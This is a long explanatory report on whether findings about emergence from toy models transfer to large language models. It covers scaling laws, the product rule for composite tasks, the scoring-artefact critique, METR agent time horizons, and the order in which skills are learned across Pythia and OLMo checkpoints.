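# Whether toy-model findings about emergence transfer to large language models

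## What toy models of emergence claim and what transfer would mean

In research on language models, emergence means that a capability goes from absent to present over a short range of training or model size. In the usual example, small models get almost no three-digit sums right, but a much larger model of the same design gets most of them right. Many explanations of emergence come from toy models, which are small neural networks trained on synthetic data that researchers generate from rules they chose. This research has produced definite claims, for example that an ability made of several parts appears suddenly, after the model has learned the parts.

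Large language models learn from text whose rules nobody wrote down, so a claim that holds for a toy model may fail for them. Transfer means that the claim holds for the large model too. Researchers could use a theory of sudden gains that transferred to predict a capability before anyone had seen it, but a theory that held only for toy models would give them false predictions or none.

### How a language model learns

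A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over a vast body of text. After each batch, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Nobody labels the text or specifies which skills the model should acquire, but many tasks reduce to prediction. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of translation: a model that correctly continues the prompt "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" has translated the phrase.

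Next-token loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. Researchers average the loss over many tokens and track the average as it falls.

It falls with surprising regularity. A scaling law is a fitted formula for the fall, and a common form is

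L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of either removes. Researchers fit the remaining constants to smaller training runs and then extrapolate. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters halve the term A/N^α. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, put the range over which such loss curves have held at more than seven orders of magnitude.

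However, the formula gives only the average improvement expected in prediction. As Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, it doesn't show which skills a model acquires or in what order. To find that out, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They can test each copy and plot a capability against training time. Researchers often use Pythia, a family of open models from the non-profit EleutherAI. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports 154 public checkpoints for each Pythia model: one from before training starts, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and then one every thousand steps up to step 143,000.

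Training also involves chance. A seed is the random number that fixes a model's starting weights and, in some studies, the order of its data. Two runs with the same design but different seeds yield different models, and the difference can exceed the effect under study. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that such randomness alone shifted benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in models of 1.3 billion parameters.

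### What counts as emergence

The definition that set off the current debate comes from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that extrapolating a scaling law from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. Each point on their graphs is a separate finished model. The horizontal axis shows the computation used to train it, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the vertical axis shows its score. As training computation increases, scores stay near chance for a long stretch and then climb.

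Wei and colleagues give the example of a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, which corresponds to 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters. The task alone therefore doesn't determine the threshold, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data, among other things, may lower it.

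The model size at which an ability emerges also depends on how accurate a model must be to count as having it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures for three-digit addition of 1% accuracy at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In these figures, most of the rise comes after the size at which Wei and colleagues say the ability emerges.

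All of this is emergence over model scale. Most toy studies instead measure emergence over training time, following one network from its first step to its last and recording when a capability appears. A capability could grow gradually during the training of every model large enough to learn it, yet look abrupt on a graph of finished models of different sizes, because the smaller ones never learn it. Evidence about one axis is therefore weak evidence about the other. A few studies use a third axis, the number of relevant examples in the training data.

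Researchers dispute what "emergence" means. This is separate from the criticism, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the jumps in performance come from all-or-nothing scoring. Krakauer and colleagues object that emergence has never required suddenness in the study of complex systems. There, it means that a system can be described in a new, shorter way that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without following each molecule. They would reserve the term for models that succeed at a task and have also formed new, simplified internal representations for it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly criticises the 2022 definition for describing the shape of curves and leaving out the mechanism inside the model.

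The complaint is fair, because two curves of the same shape can have different causes. But anyone with the models and a test can apply the behavioural sense of emergence, and the mechanism can still be studied separately. The behavioural sense, with the axis named each time, is the right one for the toy-model claims.

### Why researchers build toy models

Natural text is poorly suited to studying how a model learns a particular skill, such as answering questions that take several steps. Nobody knows how many such questions a web-scale corpus contains, how many steps each one takes, or which other skills it requires.

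Allen-Zhu built a synthetic task, Depo, that removes those unknowns. The network reads a scrambled set of links between made-up items and must name the item k links after a given one, without writing down the items in between. The experimenter sets the number of items and the largest k, and can generate unlimited new problems. Allen-Zhu compares such tasks to the frictionless planes of physics.

One advantage of controlling the rules is that the experimenter knows the parts of every task. A component skill is an ability that a study treats as one part of a larger task, such as putting a word in capitals. A composite task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", needs two or more component skills. In a toy model, this division into parts is a fact about the data, whereas in natural text it is the researcher's guess about what the model does. Even in a toy model, the network may reach the answer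 another way.

The experimenter can also change how often one concept occurs while holding everything else fixed, and can afford to repeat the runs. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, estimates that one of his synthetic runs takes about 10 to 128 hours on a single graphics processor. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes some 40,000 hours on a faster processor, or roughly $100,000. Because of that cost, he did not repeat the large runs with new seeds and spent the money on trying different learning rates instead. Measuring how much the moment of emergence varies by chance requires many seeds, which is much more affordable with toy models.

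What such experiments license is a separate matter. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, who trained an image generator on simple coloured shapes, liken their method to the use of mice and fruit flies in neuroscience. Biologists study a mechanism in the simpler animal and form a hypothesis, which they then have to test in the human brain. The comparison comes with a warning. Nobody applies a neural mechanism from a mouse directly in human medicine, and Okawa and colleagues ask readers not to treat their observations as conclusions about large generative models either. They offer concepts, variables worth controlling, and hypotheses. (Their network also drew pictures, so for language the distance is longer still.)

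Toy experiments and the theory around them have put forward eight claims that people have since tried to check on large language models, or could:

- Success on a composite task is the product of success on its component skills, so steady progress on each part during training produces a late and sudden rise in the whole.
- A model learns component skills before the composite tasks that need them.
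- As models grow, they can combine more skills in a single answer, including combinations that their training data never contained.
- A model can use a concept in new combinations only once the training data contain enough examples of it.
- Average loss falls smoothly with scale because it sums over a great many skills, each of which a model acquires in a sudden step.
- The moment at which a single capability appears during training is partly random, so runs that differ only in their seed may acquire it at very different times.
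- A model can possess a capability internally for some stretch of training before ordinary prompts bring it out.
- Linking two facts without writing out the step between them is an ability of its own, which a model may lack even when it knows both facts.

### Three tests of transfer

Saying that a toy result "holds" in large models can mean several things, each of which needs separate evidence. This report distinguishes them with three tests devised for the purpose. The field has not agreed on these tests or any others.

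A toy-model finding could transfer to a large model in three senses. The first is that the large model shows the same pattern, so its behaviour over training or scale has the same shape as the toy's. The second is that the behaviour has the same cause. Showing this takes more than similar curves. Researchers have to intervene, for example by changing how often a concept occurs in the training data or by disabling part of the network, and find the effect that the toy explanation implies. The third is that the toy result leads to a correct prediction about a large model, made before anyone has checked and specific enough that it could have been wrong.

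Animal research has long had a similar set of criteria. Tadenev and Burgess (2019), in *Model validity for preclinical studies in precision medicine*, describe face validity (the animal shows the features of the disease), construct validity (it shows them for the right reasons) and predictive validity (results in the animal predict results in patients). *Logical fallacies in animal model research* notes that even in this field, no standard is universally accepted.

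Tadenev and Burgess also show that a model can meet some of the criteria and fail others. One strain of mouse carries five human gene variants linked to Alzheimer's disease, and it develops amyloid deposits, loses neurons and does badly on cognitive tests. Yet at the time of their review, Alzheimer's mice had mostly predicted poorly what happens in patients. Mouse models of spinal muscular atrophy did better. Those mice carried the human gene whose faulty processing determines how severe the disease is, and a drug that corrects the processing was later approved.

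A language-model result can diverge in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested open models on 91 small tasks, some of them composites of others, and scored the models by exact-match accuracy, which counts only fully correct answers. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts, as the toy claim describes. The other 22 cases were exceptions.

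They then tried to reconstruct the learning curve of each composite from those of other tasks, weighted by how similar the model's internal activity was. Using only the simple tasks, the estimates were off by 0.19 to 0.32 on average, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. When other composites were also included, the average error was 0.07 to 0.20. Neither set of estimates was strictly a forecast, because the method estimated a composite's score at each moment from the other tasks' scores at that same moment. The order of learning roughly passes the first test here but fails the third, because an observer can't predict from progress on the parts when the model will learn the whole.

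A test of transfer can also be inconclusive. Allen-Zhu took a set of findings about network design from synthetic tasks and models below 100 million parameters, and checked them in models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. Most held. One small addition to the network, which mixes information between neighbouring tokens, had shown no clear benefit in an ordinary-text experiment with 100 billion training tokens, but gave a gain in every matched comparison at a trillion or more. But the toy finding that some designs learn multi-step retrieval more slowly than others was neither confirmed nor contradicted, because no model reliably beat guessing on even a two-step question.

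The evidence is also limited because tracking emergence during training requires checkpoints, which the companies behind the most capable models seldom release. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) observes that fully open models, whose makers also publish data and code, are much rarer than closed models or models with only public weights. Some open models are very large, but usable training histories are harder to find than final weights. According to *Learning to Read Out*, SmolLM3 has a checkpoint only about every 94 billion tokens, so any change that starts and finishes between two checkpoints looks instantaneous, even if it was gradual. Liu and colleagues, who needed fairly dense checkpoints, studied models no larger than 13 billion parameters, whereas the largest model on the graphs that Wei and colleagues published in 2022 had 540 billion.

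## Whether success on a composite task is the product of success on its parts

A composite task succeeds only when all of its parts do. If a task has three parts, and each succeeds 30% of the time independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). At 80% per part, the whole task succeeds about 51% of the time, and at 95% per part, about 86%.

Okawa and colleagues proposed that multiplying success rates in this way partly explains emergence as model size and computation increase. Their evidence is about emergence over training time, in a toy model that draws coloured shapes.

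### The experiment with coloured shapes

The toy model was a diffusion model, a network that generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Every training picture showed one circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. A three-digit code specified which combination the network should draw. The three concepts of shape, color and size have two values each, which makes eight classes of picture, but the 5,000 training pictures came from only four: the large red circle and the three classes that differ from it in a single concept.

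The other four classes were held out. Three of them are one change away from a training class, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, is two changes away from every training class.

During each epoch (one pass through the training data), Okawa and colleagues had the network generate 50 pictures and ran three simple classifiers, called probes, on them. Each probe estimated the probability that one attribute (shape, colour or size) matched the request. The score for a class was the product of the three probabilities.

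The network learned the classes in order of their distance from the training data. By epoch 4 it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about epoch 10 it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour in training. Around epoch 20 it began to use blue for held-out classes one change away from the training data. It learned to draw the small blue triangle last, abruptly, at around epoch 40. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth concept, the network again learned the classes in order of distance.

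A second score for the small blue triangle gave credit for each concept separately. The network seemed to improve smoothly on this additive score because partly correct pictures earned credit. For example, a small red triangle has two of the three concepts right, so averaging the concept scores gives about 0.67, while multiplying them gives almost zero.

This is weaker support for the product rule than it looks. The score was defined as a product, so the experiment couldn't have revealed any other relation between the whole and its parts. The separate probe results also show that the parts didn't improve steadily together. Colour lagged until the final stage of training and held the whole score back. When two of the three factors are close to 1, the product roughly equals the third, so the late jump came mostly from the late learning of one concept. That fits the broader idea that a composite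 task needs all its parts at once, but it isn't an example of several middling abilities multiplying into a sudden gain.

Okawa and colleagues also tried photographs of celebrities' faces, classified by gender, smile and hair colour. The order by distance held only partly. One held-out combination improved before the classes the network had trained on, and they attributed this to the gender imbalance in the photographs.

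### What the formula predicts

Okawa and colleagues also offer a formula for how long a composite ability takes to appear. Suppose a task needs n component skills, and at every training step the network has probability p of acquiring any given skill it still lacks. It misses that skill in one step with probability 1 − p, and in t steps running with probability (1 − p)^t. By step t it therefore has the skill with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the skills are independent and the network never forgets one, it has all n of them with probability

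P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

To find when P reaches some chosen level P*, set the two equal and solve for t:

t* = ln(1 − P*^(1/n)) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole step. With p = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Component skills needed | Step at which P reaches 10% | 50% | 90% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 45 | 42 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 76 | 56 |
| 25 | 48 | 71 | 107 | 59 |

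The delay grows with the logarithm of n, the number of skills. Going from 5 skills to 25 adds 31 steps to the 50% point, and going from 25 to 125 adds another 31. On this account, a task with 25 parts takes only about five times as long as a task with one.

The last column gives less support to the claim that the rise is sudden. Okawa and colleagues describe the curves as much sharper for tasks with more parts, which is true relative to the length of the wait before the rise. But measured in training steps, the rise gets slightly longer as n increases, and settles at about 60 steps. The formula therefore produces a long flat start followed by a rise of roughly fixed duration, which looks like a jump after a long wait or on a logarithmic time axis.

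P is the chance that a training run has acquired every skill, so its smooth S-shape describes an average over many runs rather than the learning curve of a single run. Within a single run, each skill switches from absent to present in one step, and the composite task does the same when the last skill arrives. The formula therefore assumes that each part is acquired suddenly. It also assumes that a network with all the parts can combine them without further learning, and whether this is true of language models is a separate question.

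### The same arithmetic as a scoring artefact

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used nearly the same mathematics to argue that emergence over model scale is mostly an illusion. They start from the scaling law. If next-token loss falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. If an answer is n tokens long, the scorer accepts only a fully correct answer, and the tokens are independent, then exact-match accuracy is the single-token probability raised to the power n.

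If a model's accuracy is 0.6 per token, its exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers is 0.6^10 = 0.006, and it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions. At 0.9 per token, exact-match accuracy is 0.9^10 = 0.35, and at 0.99 it is 0.99^10 = 0.90. A model that improves gradually from 0.6 to 0.99 per token therefore seems to go from incapable to competent, although its share of wrong tokens falls gradually from four in ten to one in a hundred.

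Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not independent and treat the formula as an approximation. They tested it on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump for answers of four or five digits, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected for a product of equal factors.

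Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported many cases of emergence. More than 92% of the reported cases were scored by exact match or by a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks when the model puts its highest probability on the right option. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models on the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that larger models do better, but that there is no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

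The product account and the mirage account therefore predict the same curve. In both, gradual improvement on the parts can produce performance on the whole task that stays near zero and then climbs. They disagree about whether the climb reflects a real change in the model. Okawa and colleagues hold that a network that cannot yet draw a small blue triangle lacks an ability it later gains. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nothing abrupt happens, and the scoring method makes smooth improvement look abrupt.

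Exact-match accuracy and edit distance are both valid measures, and much of this disagreement depends on how useful a partly correct answer is. A customer who needs a five-digit total gains nothing from four correct digits if the fifth is wrong, so for that customer the jump in exact-match accuracy is a real improvement, however edit distance changes. Edit distance, which changes more smoothly, is more useful for finding out whether the model changed suddenly or whether small models already showed signs of the ability.

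Sharp gains don't always disappear under a better score. Wei and colleagues had already checked three BIG-Bench tasks in which models write free text, using scores that give partial credit for answers close to the target, and found the jumps on every score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script among the tasks where sharp gains persist. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

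The product explanation is harder to apply to multiple-choice tests, because the answer is a single choice and there are no per-token probabilities to multiply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that checkpoints' performance on two such tests, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value and then improved. This held for accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. The paper plots performance against loss, not model size, so the result doesn't directly contradict the GPT-3 arithmetic result, but it does show that a threshold can still appear with a continuous score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different seeds still fell into separate clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous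 measure of error.

The mirage argument is best taken as a correct explanation of one kind of jump, which occurs when the answer is long and only a fully correct answer gets credit. It is also a reason for caution when testing the product rule on large models, because if the score is itself a product, a curve with the shape the rule predicts is no evidence about how the model learns.

### Long tasks as products of many steps

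The probability of completing ten steps equals the probability of completing the first, times the probability of completing the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. This is a rule of probability, so it holds for any model. The product rule becomes an empirical claim only when the factors are obtained another way, for example by testing each part alone and assuming that it works equally well within the whole task.

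Tasks that repeat one simple step many times permit such a test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the simplest assumptions: each step succeeds with the same probability p, steps are independent, and one error ruins the task. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an overall success rate of s = 0.5, a model that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy, which a short benchmark might barely detect, makes the achievable task ten times longer.

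To see whether real models behave this way, they gave open models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt included both the dictionary and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

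All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in over half of its attempts. If its accuracy per turn were constant, it would have to be about 0.955 or lower to produce this result, which doesn't match a nearly perfect start. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy at each turn and found that it declined as the task went on.

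Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop in accuracy: the growing length of the text the model had to read, and the errors in it. To separate them, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still below its starting level for most models, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of errors. They call this tendency of models to make more mistakes after seeing their own past mistakes "self-conditioning", and suggest that it comes from pretraining, since a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-ridden text with errors.

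Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost eliminated the loss of accuracy due to length but still showed self-conditioning. Reasoning helped counter this effect. Qwen3 models trained to write out their thinking before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer in the record was wrong.

In a separate test, the models had to add up many numbers within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues recorded the longest list that each could sum with at least 80% accuracy:

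| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate, it would make about one every 10,000 steps. The gaps between these 2025 models show how small differences in reliability become large differences in the length of task a model can complete.

In large models, as in toy models, longer chains fail more often, and small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the chains a model can complete. Unlike in toy models, the steps are not independent, at least when the model answers without thinking first. The accuracy of each step then depends on what happened before it, so multiplying the first-step accuracy by itself overestimates success on the whole chain.

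It is less certain how far this applies to practical work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They made these judgements by hand, on tasks where even the correctness of a single step is debatable.

### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

The most widely used data on long, realistic tasks come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running code. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has agents attempt the same tasks. Task length is measured by how long the task takes these people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its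 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it has an 80% chance.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a human would need. He pictured a task as a long series of subtasks, each of which could end the attempt. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

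This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. It implies that every agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

The assumption of a constant failure rate worked less well as a prediction. In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on its original set of tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half.

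Ord gave up the hypothesis two months later. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter k for how the failure rate changes. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and lower values mean that failure becomes less likely as an attempt goes on. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.15, which is closer to what METR reported for Opus 4.5 but still above it. Ord said he was puzzled that the estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was much like that for other agents, and added that there is little data on any one model.

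However, differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can also lower the ratio, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. On tasks that take 2.6 hours, it succeeds on 16% of the hard ones and 84% of the easy ones, for an average of 50%. On tasks that take about 38 minutes, it averages 80%. The ratio of these lengths is about 0.24, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.25, though on either kind of task alone it would be 0.32. If the half-lives differ by a factor of 100, the ratio drops to 0.15. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easy ones, so the average failure rate declines even though the rate on each task stays constant.

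Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works it out for the curve that METR uses. METR models the probability of success on a task of human length t as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Success is 80% when (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the ratio of the horizons is 4^(−1/β). A ratio of 0.25 corresponds to β = 1, and the 0.09 of Opus 4.5 to a β of about 0.58. Zhao shows that whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce the curve exactly. So can rates that rise during a task and, if β is below 1, rates that fall. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

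The formula also shows that METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. Both horizons come from one fitted curve, so the 80% horizon adds only the curve's slope to the 50% horizon. A few failures on very short tasks, or a few successes on very long ones, will flatten the whole curve, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the agent does no worse on half-hour tasks. The choice of curve alone probably explains little of the gap between 0.32 and 0.09, since a METR curve as steep as a constant-rate curve at the 50% point would have a ratio of 0.37. The choice matters more further from the 50% point. According to Ord, a Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve implies, and both curves fit the data about equally well.

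METR's results show that difficulty varies between tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task were a string of independent chances to fail, all at the same rate, nearly all of the tasks would have had mixed results over repeated attempts. Zhao reports a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian that repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts. He also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

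Newer data don't support the constant rate either. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives new estimates for 14 models that mostly lie within the earlier margins of error. In Zhao's fits to the individual attempts on the newer set, β is above 1 for only one of 20 models, so the other 19 have ratios of 0.25 or less. His results on the original set were more mixed, with slopes for o3 and GPT-5 that imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, fairly close to Ord's 0.32.

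The pairs for the most recent models are less reliable than those for older models. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that the estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of analysis as agents solve more of the tasks. Correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

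Repeated attempts at the same task provide information that the curve does not. If an agent fails at a constant rate, two attempts at a half-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at an hour-long task of the same difficulty. This also holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at both lengths. In Zhao's reanalysis of the newer task set, the median result for the strongest agents was that two half-hour attempts both succeeded about as often as one attempt at a 43-minute task. Under a constant failure rate, requiring four successes in a row should also shrink the 50% horizon by a factor of 4, but a separate analysis that Zhao cites found a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

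Taken at face value, this suggests the opposite of Ord's revised view. Repeated attempts agree with one another more than constant rates allow, as they would if the risk of failure rose during a task, for example because one error makes others more likely. A more ordinary explanation would be that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent, in which case the risk need not change during an attempt.

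Zhao's result is also fragile. It comes from a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code. The margin of error excluded a constant rate for nine of the ten strongest agents on the newer tasks, but for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks whose human completion times had been measured rather than estimated. And if attempts launched together share a fault, such as a broken server, their results will agree for reasons unrelated to the task.

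To separate these explanations, researchers would need tasks that agents attempt repeatedly at several lengths, with the difficulty of each minute held fixed. The running sum that Sinha and colleagues used is such a task, though a very simple one. Past errors raised the rate of new errors in models that answered immediately but did not change it in the Qwen3 models that reasoned first.

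## Whether language models learn the parts before the whole

If a composite task succeeds only when all of its parts do, a model should learn the parts first. The toy network that drew coloured shapes did so, learning the small blue triangle last. Liu and colleagues looked for the same order in open language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They propose an "implicit curriculum" in which different models acquire skills in the same stable order, from parts to wholes, even though nobody arranges the pretraining text into lessons.

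### One composite task, step by step

Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. They also chained simple operations into 38 composite tasks. Because they built the chains, they know which operations each one contains, but they don't claim that a model's internal computation divides the same way.

In one composite task, the model must write the gerund (the -ing form) of a verb in capitals. The prompt shows some solved examples and then a new word, such as "run", for which only "RUNNING" counts as correct. Two other tests measure the parts separately, one by having the model turn 179 verbs into gerunds and the other by having it capitalise the 26 letters of the alphabet.

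The study's main threshold for counting a task as learned is 80% accuracy. Suppose a model passes the capitals test after 60 billion training tokens and the gerund test after 100 billion. If it passes the composite test after 140 billion, the result fits the hypothesis. If it passes after 80 billion, it has learned the composite before one of its parts, which Liu and colleagues call a weak inversion. If it passes after 40 billion, it has learned the composite before both parts, which is a strong inversion.

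The models come from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. One of the two LLM360 models was trained mainly on natural language, and the other on a mixture with much more code. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion training tokens, although Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion. The checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart, so a part and a whole that a model learned at different times can first appear at the same checkpoint. These ties count in favour of the hypothesis, which requires only that the whole emerge no earlier than its parts.

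### What the inversions reveal

Liu and colleagues counted 19 weak and 3 strong inversions among their 76 cases, but they never define a case. They said they would check every combination of composite, part and model, which would give about 700 cases for nine models. There were 38 composites, so they may have counted two parts or two models for each, but neither the paper nor its appendix supports either reading. Counting two parts also fits badly with strong inversions, which involve both parts at once. The 71% of cases that fit the hypothesis (54 of 76) is therefore not a rate for a typical model.

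It is still well above chance. If a model learned a composite and its two parts in random order, with no ties, the composite would come first, second or last in a third of cases each, or about 25.

A result near chance was never likely, because a model that can't form gerunds can answer "RUNNING" only by luck. Under the product rule, a model that is 80% accurate on each of two parts gets only 64% on the composite task, and it needs about 89% on each part to reach 80%. The composite would therefore cross an 80% threshold later than its parts even if the model needed no extra learning to combine them.

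Composites that no model learns could inflate the count further. When comparing models, Liu and colleagues ranked every task a model never learned as tied for last. Of the 38 composites, 14 involve spelling something backwards, and Liu and colleagues note that accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. If they also ranked unlearned tasks last in the 76 cases, which they don't specify, the unlearned composites fit the hypothesis automatically.

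The inversions are more informative because the hypothesis rules them out. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The separate test of that skill uses whole sentences. For example, the model must answer "t" when given "the cat went up the tree". The composite tasks use single words, as when the model must turn "afghanistan" into "A". A composite task may therefore be easier than the test of its part, and these inversions most likely occur because the two tests don't measure the same skill.

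The gerund example has a similar mismatch, since capitalising "b" is not quite the same as capitalising "running". In another composite task, the model must reverse "Afghanistan" and give the first letter of the result. It can answer "n" by reading the last letter of the original word, without reversing it. Liu and colleagues cite Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found that language models solve some composite tasks by first computing the intermediate result and others directly.

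Factual knowledge raises the same difficulty. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts across checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. If the model stored each fact once for general use, a fact learned for one task should have become available at the same time in every other task the model could already do. This happened only to a limited extent. A model can therefore pass a test of a component skill without being able to use that skill in a composite task.

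### How far models agree on the order

Agreement between models is better evidence, because two models could logically learn translation and arithmetic in different orders. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models learn tasks in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for the two LLM360 models, even though they were trained on different data. Models generally learned to copy strings and resolve simple pronouns first, then to change between capitals and lower case, then to form plurals and gerunds, and then to translate. They learned most composites and harder problems later.

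The agreement weakens considerably when the threshold is relative, meaning that a model has learned a task once it reaches some fraction of its own best accuracy on it. The appendix compares the definitions over 36 pairs:

| When a task counts as learned | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
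| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues argue that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. If a model's best score on a task is 10%, it reaches half of that at 5%, which may be luck. Some of the tests are small enough to support this argument. Three of the simple ones have ten questions or fewer, so one lucky guess adds ten percentage points or more.

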